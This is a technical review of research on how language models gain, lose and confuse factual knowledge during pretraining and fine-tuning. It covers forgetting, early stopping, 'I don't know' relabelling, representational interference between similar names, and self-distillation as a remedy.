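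If the gain from seeing a fact fades completely before the fact next appears, the gains never accumulate. Suppose the gain lasts for 10 billion tokens and the fact appears once every 20 billion. The model then starts from nothing each time, so longer training doesn't help. Chang and colleagues propose that this explains why models don't learn rare facts however long pretraining lasts. It would also explain why many individual errors survive a long run even though the correct answer is in the data. But the threshold is a hypothesis. They estimated when the gain would reach zero by extending the fitted lines, and they expect the true threshold to differ between kinds of facts.

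Chang and colleagues found that longer pretraining didn't make OLMo better at learning from each encounter with a passage. The immediate gain was about the same after 170 billion tokens as after 1.5 trillion, though it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one. In Zucchet and colleagues' runs, by contrast, new groups of people became easier to learn as training went on. The two results may be compatible, because Zucchet and colleagues' small model was still forming its attention patterns, and OLMo had probably formed them long before the first checkpoint that Chang and colleagues used.

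Forgetting was also much milder in OLMo than in the biography model. The invented passages made up a tiny part of each batch and the rest was ordinary pretraining text, so the model kept seeing old facts, which in effect acted as replay. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, their estimate of how long a gain would last shrank by a factor of dozens.

### Do errors settle down by the end of pretraining?

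If facts keep fading and returning, a model's hallucination rate may not settle even late in pretraining. In *Hallucination Detox*, Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues (2024) looked for this in 16 of the open Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. Their measures included exact match on the question-answering test HaluEval, the quality of news summaries, and SelfCheckGPT, which scores how much a model's answers contradict each other. The scores went up and down until the last checkpoint, and the best exact-match scores came earlier. Larger models contradicted themselves about as much as smaller ones.

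Some of this movement must be noise. Suppose that a model has stopped learning, but on 200 of 1,000 questions it has an even chance of being right at any checkpoint. Its score will then vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and the best and worst of 20 checkpoints will typically be about 2.6 points apart. The best score will come before the final checkpoint 19 times out of 20, because 19 of the 20 checkpoints are earlier. So the finding that earlier checkpoints did best doesn't show that later training made the models worse. Testing each checkpoint several times with different prompts and random samples would show how much of the movement is noise.

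However, some of the difference between neighbouring checkpoints may not be measurement error. Chang and colleagues' results imply that a checkpoint should do slightly better on facts from recent training data and slightly worse on facts from much earlier data. Neighbouring checkpoints can therefore recall different facts even if neither is better overall.

SelfCheckGPT is also a flawed measure of factual error because a consistent answer can be false. It gives a perfect score to a model that names the same wrong birthplace every time and a poor score to one that alternates between the right birthplace and a wrong one. The biography experiment suggests this matters in practice. As training continued past the plateau, the small model concentrated its probability on particular wrong answers about strangers, which a consistency measure would probably have recorded as an improvement.

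Mohammadzadeh and colleagues studied confabulations, which they define as different answers to the same or similar questions, so a consistency measure suits their purpose. Their results support the narrower claim that a falling loss doesn't guarantee more consistent answers. They provide less evidence about whether particular falsehoods persist.

### Following single facts through open models

To see whether a model keeps losing and relearning the same facts, researchers need frequent checkpoints and a record of the text it was trained on between them. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) produced both in *LMEnt*. They marked every mention of a person, place or organisation that their software could identify in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on the text. They could then find each passage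 in which a question's subject and answer appeared together.

They tested a billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of short questions about subjects of varying popularity. The model both gained and lost facts in the intervals between tests. Frequent exposure made a fact more likely to be learned, but not safe. Of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval, the model forgot 5.2%, while it learned 8% of those that appeared at most ten times. It learned the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was at its lowest. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate slows forgetting. (Most answers remained wrong, however. The suite's overall accuracy on PopQA was only 7.4%, compared with 66% on questions whose subject and answer often occur together.)

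Some of these changes will also be on questions where the model had no clear preference between answers. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often each answer flipped between right and wrong over six checkpoints, then tried to override it by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome." The more often an answer had flipped during training, the more readily the final model accepted the false statement. Flips therefore seem to identify facts that the model has learned only weakly, which they would not do if they were just scoring errors.

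In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested whether extra passes over correct text help models retain weakly learned facts, using real facts that had changed. They continued training OLMo 7B and two Llama models on the latest versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages related to 100 people and places. After each epoch, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place. The loss fell steadily, but recall rose and fell. In OLMo, recall peaked at up to 49% in the second epoch and then declined.

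Mousavi and colleagues also counted a person or place as learned when recall reached 60%, and as forgotten when it dropped below that. By this measure, the models repeatedly learned and forgot the same people and places. The measure probably exaggerates the instability, because there were only ten questions about each person or place, so a single changed answer can be enough to cross the 60% threshold.

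Their longest run provides stronger evidence. They trained the smallest Llama model, with a billion parameters, for 100 epochs on only the main page for each person or place. Average recall peaked between the third and fifth epochs, then collapsed and never recovered. Scores on unrelated reasoning and knowledge tests also dropped sharply within the first ten epochs, so the model may have lost general ability as well as these particular facts. Repeating the same pages word for word may have worsened the decline, given the earlier results on varied wording.

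The training text contained the missing answers. When the researchers gave this model the right page with each question, it passed the 60% mark for 52 people and places, compared with 23 at its best checkpoint after ordinary training on the larger set of pages.

### Right in one format, wrong in another

Whether training appears to have corrected an error can also depend on the test. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed factual recall through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and the final model. For questions whose answer is a name, the correct answer was among the model's ten most probable fairly early in training, before the model ranked it first. A test that scores only the top answer would record the same failure whether the correct answer was close to the top or far down the ranking.

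Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, traced 230 simple facts through 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from early pretraining to the end of post-training. The facts included countries' capitals and the instruments that musicians play. To compare different kinds of question, they tested each fact in six formats, including an open question, a multiple-choice question and a statement to judge true or false. A fact counted as known in a format when the model's probability for the correct answer, averaged over ten phrasings and adjusted for chance, was high enough.

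In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that Elhelo and colleagues could test, a model that knew a fact in one format still couldn't use it in another format it had already mastered by the expected checkpoint. If the model kept one copy of each fact and used it for every kind of question, the fact should have been available in both formats. For the larger 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%, though it fell to 33.5% under a stricter definition of knowing, which left fewer cases to test. Facts that the model first learned to produce usually carried over to other formats, but the model often couldn't produce facts it had first learned to recognise.

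So a developer who checks progress with multiple-choice questions may record an error as corrected while users who ask open questions still get the wrong answer. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, and tested whether each model could produce the answers and whether it could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The models learned to recognise the answers first, and the loss curve did not show that they couldn't yet produce them. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, but recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Zucchet and colleagues tested only whether the small model could produce the answer, so the collapse in their biography experiment may overstate how much it had lost.

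Davidson and colleagues also rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued training the models on only the rewritten sentences. The models switched almost completely to producing the new answer. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still answered yes, as they did for the new one. The training text had never stated that the old answer was wrong. If training on corrections works the same way for falsehoods, a model may stop producing a false claim unprompted but still answer yes when a user asks whether it is true.

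## Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts and the effect of further epochs

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it worse at recalling facts it does know, and extra epochs usually add to the damage. This happened in the small biography models, where the facts were about invented people. Gekhman and colleagues tested it with real facts in a much larger model, PaLM 2-S, by varying how many of the training questions had answers the model didn't know.

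### Sorting facts by prior knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues sorted the facts in EntityQuestions into four levels, using the 170 answers that PaLM 2-S gave to each question across ten prompts before fine-tuning. They call this method SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

| Level | Rule | Share of facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | Top answer right under all ten prompts | 24% |
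| Maybe known | Top answer right under some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer always wrong, but at least one random sample right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems reliable, because none of the fine-tuned models in the comparison below answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. The share of unknown facts varied by question type and was about 5% for the country a place is in and 53% for a person's birthplace. A training set of unknown facts could therefore have been dominated by birthplaces, so Gekhman and colleagues kept the mix of question types the same throughout.

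Every training set contained 6,142 questions of 12 types, and training ran for 50 epochs of about 48 steps each. The 10,481 test questions were of the same 12 types, but the researchers removed any training examples that overlapped with them. The training data therefore couldn't supply test answers that the model lacked, and differences in test accuracy had to come mainly from facts the model could produce before fine-tuning, so Gekhman and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

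### Early stopping compared with 50 epochs

Early stopping means keeping the version of the model that does best on a separate set of development questions. Gekhman and colleagues compared this version, reached after 5 to 10 epochs, with the fully fitted one after 50. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at early stopping and after 50 epochs. Four of the five training sets each contained facts from a single level, and the fifth had the natural mix.

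| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
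| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

Training on unknown facts alone did the most harm. Between early stopping and epoch 50, the model lost about 980 right answers to highly known questions and 440 to maybe known ones. It gained about 110 on weakly known questions and 90 on unknown ones. So the extra epochs did correct some errors, but they introduced about seven times as many. (These are net changes within each level, so the number of answers that changed is probably larger.)

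The same 50 epochs did almost no harm when the model already had some grasp of the training facts. With maybe known facts, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 43.2%, which wasn't statistically significant. That run had as many examples and steps as the one on unknown facts, so the length of training alone can't explain the damage from unknown facts.

Maybe known facts were also better training material than highly known ones. At early stopping, the model trained on maybe known facts correctly answered 69.9% of the maybe known test questions, compared with 60.1% for the model trained on highly known facts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs training on facts it knows less firmly to retrieve such facts later. A developer who kept only examples the model already answers perfectly would lose that benefit.

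### Why the damage comes late

When half of the training facts were unknown, the model at early stopping had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. (A model has fitted an example when it gives the training answer to that question.)

A likely reason the model learns unknown facts more slowly is that the known examples have much more in common. The model can already produce their answers at least some of the time, so training mostly teaches it to retrieve what it has stored, and each example helps with the others. An unknown fact needs a new link between one name and one answer, which helps with hardly any other question, so the model needs more passes to learn it.

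In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, unknown examples did almost no harm until the model fitted them. The researchers compared models trained on the full dataset with models trained after the unknown examples were removed. With early stopping, the two groups were almost equally accurate. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full dataset did much worse, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples.

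This also suggests why later epochs are worse than early ones. Once the model has fitted the known examples, they have little effect on its parameters, so most of the remaining change probably comes from the unknown ones. The pattern was the same with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

Learning unfamiliar facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. On seven of these, including who founded an organisation, accuracy fell by up to 6 percentage points, compared with up to 14 on the trained types, such as where a place is.

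### What the linear relation establishes

After each epoch, Gekhman and colleagues counted how many known and unknown examples the model had fitted, and estimated a linear formula for test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples that the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the training set is unknown, fitting all of that half raises U from 0 to 0.5, which lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the actual run with that mix, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across runs and epochs. For the seven untrained question types, the coefficients are 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U, and the formula accounts for 95% of the variation.

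On its own this is only a correlation, because within each run U rises along with any other effect of long training. Measurements from successive epochs of one run also aren't independent, so the 86% is weaker evidence than it looks. The case for causation depends on the other two results. Removing the unknown examples removed most of the late damage, and training for 50 epochs on maybe known facts caused hardly any damage.

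The relation isn't exactly linear, either. For the training set with only unknown facts, the formula predicts 28.6% after 50 epochs, but the actual figure was 25.8%. The formula also can't identify which facts a model will lose, or whether the model has erased them or just fails to retrieve them. Gekhman and colleagues count both cases as hallucinations.

They also tested only one model, on short questions, partly because sorting the facts required more than 15 million model answers. The effect may well have the same direction in other settings, but there is little reason to expect the same coefficients.

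### Questions the model could never answer

Gekhman and colleagues measured the loss of facts that the model had already learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what determines a model's answer when the question is about a fact it never learned.

Their hypothesis starts from the difficulty of learning unfamiliar examples. A model that can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. The best it can do this way is a "blind guess", a single set of probabilities that it uses for every unfamiliar question. In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess that minimises the loss gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar training examples.

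Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two training sets from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In the first set, the four letters were equally common as answers. In the second, they were equally common for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both of the resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even split between all four letters, and the second model's towards an even split between B and C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference between the models.

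They then fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions. The first, trained only on the true answers, gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. For the second, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly abstained on such questions. The third had as many "I don't know" labels, but they weren't matched to unfamiliar questions, and the model abstained no more on those than on familiar ones.

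Kang and colleagues found similar behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the penalty for abstaining was the same as for a wrong answer, but abstained on them when there was no penalty for doing so.

Relabelling unfamiliar facts also protects against the harm from later epochs. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of its answers were right both times. Wrong answers stayed at about 21–22% of all questions, while with the original labels they rose from 57% to 61%. However, the relabelled data also led to fewer right answers, at 34% of all questions after 50 epochs compared with 39% with the original labels. The model also learned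 none of the new facts, since their answers were no longer in the data.

Blind guessing is a different problem from forgetting, and early stopping probably doesn't prevent it. Kang and colleagues didn't track how guessing changes from epoch to epoch, but a general pattern of answers should be easier to learn than thousands of separate facts. If so, a model whose training stops early may keep nearly everything it knew and still invent answers to questions it never could answer.

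### When a whole type of fact is new

The share of new facts in the training data may matter less than how they are distributed. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and main subject of study. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people. The known facts for fine-tuning were about half of them, and the test questions were about the other half. The unknown facts were about the remaining 1,000 people, whose biographies the model had not been trained on.

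Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a baseline model on known facts of all four types. They then replaced all the facts of one type, such as birth years, with facts about the unknown people, and left the other three types unchanged. After three epochs, accuracy on old facts of the same type averaged 23%, down 31 percentage points from the baseline's 54%. The paper's charts show this as a relative fall of about 56%. Accuracy on the other three types fell by less than one point. On real-world questions from EntityQuestions, it fell by 1.8 points from a baseline of 20%, a relative fall of about 9%.

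The next table averages the four experiments for each length of training. The last two columns give the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Epochs | Same type: baseline → new facts | Other types | Real-world questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% → 24% | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 54% → 23% | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| 5 | 53% → 25% | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| 20 | 51% → 25% | −4.2 | −1.5 |

(These averages use the detailed results of the 2025 version. In the 2026 version, accuracy on the same type again fell by more than half.)

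Most of the same-type damage appeared after one epoch, and 19 more epochs didn't deepen it. The model had fitted about half of the unknown facts by the third epoch and over 95% by the twentieth. Learning most of the rest increased the damage to other types from about one point to four. The effect on real-world questions showed no steady trend.

This starts much earlier than Gekhman and colleagues found. In their experiment, PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of the highly known questions after being fine-tuned on unknown facts alone with early stopping. The difference may be partly because the old facts in Dang and colleagues' experiment were more fragile. The model had learned them in one short stage of training, and even the baseline could produce only about half of them. Dang and colleagues also used batches of 32 examples instead of 128, so the same number of examples led to four times as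 many updates. Early stopping may therefore protect well-established facts much better than recently learned ones.

Unknown facts also seem to reduce accuracy more when the training data has no known examples of the same type. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the known examples of one type with unknown facts. Accuracy fell quickly with even a few unknown facts when they removed the remaining known examples, but when they kept them, it fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only once unknown facts dominated.

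In the 2026 version, Dang and colleagues conclude that the overall share of new facts matters less than how unfamiliar each type of fact is. The evidence supports keeping familiar examples of each type in the data. But removing a type's familiar examples also takes away the model's practice at answering that type of question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the harm done by the new facts.

The support-desk developer's model from earlier may forget less than these figures suggest. Forgetting was worst for old facts of the same type as the new ones, and a general-purpose model probably knows few of the company's product names. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on newly approved drugs risks more forgetting, because the model already knows a good deal about older drugs.

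The larger Qwen3-8B did no better. After a single epoch at half the learning rate, its accuracy on the same type was 16%, compared with 83% for its baseline. For Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 39% and 79%. Accuracy also fell on tasks that use a fact as one step of a longer answer, such as naming the country of a person's university. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on one such task using people unknown to the model, average accuracy on that task fell from 70% to 39%.

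Models trained for the same number of epochs can also have had different amounts of training. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues continued pretraining the model on the questions and answers, with one epoch in each run. With batches of 16, replacing one type with unknown facts lowered accuracy on that type from 56% to 51%. With batches of one, and so about 16 times as many updates, accuracy was 5%, compared with 42% for a baseline trained the same way. Shorter sequences and ten times as much data, which also increase the number of updates, lowered accuracy similarly.

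Dang and colleagues infer that the number of updates is what matters. This is reasonable, but each of these changes also altered something else. For example, smaller batches make each update noisier, and the larger data set may have contained more new facts. Still, a developer who halves the batch size and keeps the number of epochs the same may change the risk.

### Repairing the damage with known facts

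Later training can also undo much of this damage if it uses facts the model already knows. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts of all four types, then finished with a small set of known facts, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. They call this method KnownPatch. For comparison, they trained one model on mostly unknown facts, with all the data in random order, and another on the same amount of data with only known facts.

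Training on known facts last worked better than the random order at every share. With 5%, the model regained a substantial part of the lost accuracy. With 20%, it nearly matched the model trained only on known facts, and it did slightly better than that model on the real-world questions. The same trends held after 1, 5 and 20 epochs.

The final examples didn't include the people in the test questions, so the model can't have relearned those facts from them. Much of what it seemed to have lost must still have been in its parameters. When the researchers left one type out of the final examples, accuracy on that type still improved considerably. They attribute the recovery to restored attention to the person's name in the question. In the biography models, by contrast, replay used the people whose facts were at risk but still gave only limited protection.

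Dang and colleagues judge the method by how well the model recalls old facts. The method would look just as successful if the final examples made the model forget the new facts. That leaves open whether a developer can train a model until it has learned new facts, then repair the damage without making it forget them.

### What early stopping buys and costs

For PaLM 2-S, early stopping prevented a loss of 1.7 points of accuracy with the natural mix of facts, 4.2 when half were unknown and 11.7 when all were. It also doesn't require sorting the training data, so it takes much less work than SliCK. But Gekhman and colleagues point out that one stopping point may not suit a model that is learning many tasks at once, because each task can have a different best epoch.

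The drawback is that the model learns few of the new facts. This hardly matters if fine-tuning is only meant to teach a style or format, in which case removing the unfamiliar examples works about as well. But it is a serious problem for a developer who wants to add facts. At the epoch that preserves the most old knowledge, the model still can't answer most questions about the new material, and it will probably make something up if none of its training answers were "I don't know".

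The development questions determine which of these problems a developer sees. Gekhman and colleagues chose the stopping epoch using questions that tested the model's existing knowledge. Questions about the new facts would have favoured a much later epoch, because the model was still learning those facts long after its accuracy on old ones had peaked. A developer should therefore test the model on both kinds of question at every checkpoint.

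Freezing some of the model's parameters during fine-tuning involves much the same trade-off. Kaplan and colleagues found that it preserved old facts and still let the model learn the task, but the model didn't retain the new facts.

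## Why learning new facts damages old ones

Fine-tuning a model on facts about unfamiliar places can make it start giving the wrong country for familiar places. To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort questions by how reliably Qwen2.5-1.5B answered them. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 questions that it had answered correctly under every prompt and 8,000 that it had never answered correctly. The questions were of four types, such as which country a place is in. Throughout training, the researchers tested the model on other questions of the same types that it had also answered correctly under every prompt before fine-tuning.

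Accuracy on these held-out questions peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off at 78% once the model had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 95%, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended 11 to 12 percentage points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

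Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on questions that it had answered correctly under only some prompts. But training on only the best-known facts also did harm. It cut accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 5%, whereas accuracy stayed near 14% when the training data included unknown facts.

### Three explanations and a test

One possible cause is copied behaviour. Every fine-tuning example has an answer, even when the model could not have learned it earlier, so the model may learn to answer without relying on its stored knowledge. If so, new facts should do the same harm whatever names they contain. Another possible cause is limited capacity, where new facts replace old ones because the model can't store both. The damage should then spread widely and grow with the number of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation,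 interference. Similar names have similar internal representations, so an update for one name also affects names like it. The damage should then fall mainly on facts about similar things.

To compare these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The runs ranged from a thousand places to a million, and the model learned all the new facts in every run. Learning a million name-like places lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by 39 points, but random identifiers never lowered it by more than about 4 points, however many there were. With a million name-like places, accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points whether the researchers assigned them to real countries, invented countries or random labels.

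Copied behaviour can't explain this difference by itself, because both sets of places trained the model to answer questions whose answers it couldn't have known. It may still explain guesses about facts the model never learned, which this experiment didn't test. Limited capacity doesn't explain the difference either, since a million facts take up about the same space in both cases. Picking one of about 200 countries requires less than 8 bits, so a million such facts take up less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. On this rough estimate the model was never close to full, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a model that is.

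Random identifiers also differ from names in other ways. They all start with "Loc_", for example, which might help the model keep them apart from real places. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. They compared all four sets with real cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarities below come from the model's last layer, measured before fine-tuning. The losses come from training on 10,000 places of each kind.

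| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting increased with similarity at each step, which is better evidence for interference than the comparison of names with identifiers alone. This also increases the risk for the hospital that teaches a model about new drugs, because new drug names often share stems with older ones.

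The researchers then measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's representations of the held-out places, defining drift as one minus the cosine similarity between a place's representations before and after training. In the middle of the network, drift reached about 5% within the first epoch whichever places the model was learning. It stayed at about 5% when the new places had random identifiers, but rose to about 11% when they were name-like. The held-out places also moved relative to each other and away from the new ones, so the model wasn't just shifting all its representations together.

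### How one fact changes the answer to another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's knowledge as an associative memory, a table of numbers that turns a name into an answer. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a key k_x, a list of d numbers that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer y, such as Italy, has a direction u_y, also a list of d numbers. The memory is the matrix

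W = Σ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

where the sum runs over all the subjects in memory, f(x) is the answer that goes with x, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. For a question about x, the model gives each answer y the score

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and responds with the highest-scoring one. If every key had length 1 and were at right angles to all the others, multiplying W by Milan's key would give exactly the direction for Italy. Real keys overlap, so a question about Milan also picks up a little of what the memory holds about other places.

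Now suppose fine-tuning teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. The model converts its scores for Bergadena into probabilities p_y. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is p_y, or p_y − 1 for the correct answer, Greece. One training step therefore raises Greece's score and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. It does this by adding to the memory

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

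Here η is the learning rate, and ū = Σ p_y u_y is the average of the answer directions, each weighted by the probability the model currently gives that answer for Bergadena.

The model uses the same memory for Milan, so the score of answer y for Milan changes by

u_yᵀ ΔW k_Milan = η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ρ

The overlap between the two keys is ρ = ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩, where the angle brackets denote an inner product (multiply matching numbers and add the results). The answers determine how strong the push is, but how much of it affects Milan depends on ρ.

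For example, suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.7, and the answer directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Before the step, the model gives Bergadena a 40% chance of being in Italy and a 1% chance of being in Greece. The step raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.069, and lowers its score for Italy by 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.7, or 0.028, so Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by nearly 0.1. If the new place had a random identifier and an overlap of 0.05, the lead would shrink by about 0.007.

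As the model becomes sure that Bergadena is in Greece, ū approaches u_Greece and the push fades, which fits the way accuracy levelled off in the experiments. Accuracy may not have recovered because Milan isn't in the training data, so no example directly restores Italy's lead.

With many new facts, the pushes go towards different answers and partly cancel out, like the steps of a random walk. Their typical combined size grows with the square root of S, the sum of ρ² over all the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at

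probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where m is the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor before fine-tuning and g is some decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old fact and the learning rate, and decrease with the model's original confidence. The last of these would explain why less firmly known facts suffered more.

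The derivation makes strong simplifications. It treats the answer directions as random and assumes that every new fact has a different answer, although the same countries came up repeatedly in the experiments. It also keeps the keys fixed, although the drift measurements show that they move. Kaplan and colleagues therefore claim only that the account predicts which of two cases will cause more forgetting, not the size of the loss.

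Even the predicted order of forgetting can be wrong when the number of facts and their overlap both change. With the similarities in the table, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 200,000 (a million times 0.45²). Ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, because no cosine exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. So the measured similarities can't be the overlaps that matter for recall. Perhaps all the model's representations share a large component that doesn't affect the answer.

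### The same idea for whole answers

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland's work on learning dynamics, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends, drops the assumption that facts sit in a single matrix. It asks how one training step on question x with answer y changes the model's probabilities π for some other question x′. For a small learning rate,

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

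G is the difference between the model's probabilities for x and the training answer, and it shrinks to zero as the model learns that answer. K measures how much a parameter change that affects x also affects x′. A converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities, taking into account that probabilities must add up to one. If only the matrix W can change, K reduces to the key overlap ρ multiplied by the inner products between answer directions, which gives the formula for Milan.

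The formula describes the choice of a single token. A full answer is harder to describe because each token depends on the ones before it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the formula to full answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse too many requests, avoids this difficulty by considering only the first token of the reply.

Ren tested the idea on small Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, training them on 5,000 replies to users. For 500 of the prompts, he tracked the probabilities of related texts, such as rewordings of the training reply. Although these texts weren't in the training data, they became more probable early in training and less probable later. The overlap term K accounts for the rise. The probabilities later fell probably because the model concentrates its probability on the exact training reply,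 which leaves less for the alternatives.

The same effect could occur between questions, so training a model on an answer to question B may also make it more likely to give that answer to question A. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain hallucinations in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from its training answer to another. This is a hypothesis, because their experiments measured the probabilities of prepared texts, not whether the model's own replies were true.

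A more direct test would be to trace where a fine-tuned model's wrong answers come from. The runs in which Kaplan and colleagues replaced countries with random labels would suit this test, because a model that gave one of those labels as Milan's country could only have got it from the new facts.

### Limiting the damage

If interference reaches old facts through the model's answer scores, training might protect them by keeping those scores from changing unnecessarily. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with self-distillation, which penalises a model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one epoch on known questions and froze a copy, called the teacher. Then they trained the model on known and unknown questions together, with the loss

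total loss = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the usual prediction loss. L_distill is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the current model's at each token of the training examples, which is zero when they are identical. The weight λ, which they set to 1, determines how strongly the penalty counts. (A further setting, the temperature, sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.)

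Accuracy on the held-out questions now ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak, instead of falling by 15 points. The teacher hadn't learned the new facts, so the penalty discouraged the model from learning them, but it still learned 93.4% of them, compared with 94.6% in ordinary fine-tuning. With a λ of 1.5, it learned them much more slowly. The results also depended on when the teacher was copied. A teacher copied before any fine-tuning hadn't learned the question format and gave the worst results, and teachers copied in later epochs protected the old facts less.

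Restricting changes to the parameters worked less well. Kaplan and colleagues tried four such methods, and the best, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, ended at 83.4% on the held-out questions. A penalty on the size of parameter changes doesn't distinguish between changes that affect Milan and changes that don't. To find out which scores needed protection, the researchers applied the distillation penalty to just 76 tokens at each position in a run with 10,000 name-like places. When these were the teacher's most probable tokens, forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3. When they were random tokens, it stayed at about 10. The penalty apparently works by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

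A developer who doesn't need the new facts can freeze part of the model instead. Much of the evidence suggests that models store facts in their feed-forward layers. The next table shows how well Qwen2.5-1.5B learned new facts and kept old ones when Kaplan and colleagues trained only some of its parameters.

| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
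| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Output half of the feed-forward layers | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Input half of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
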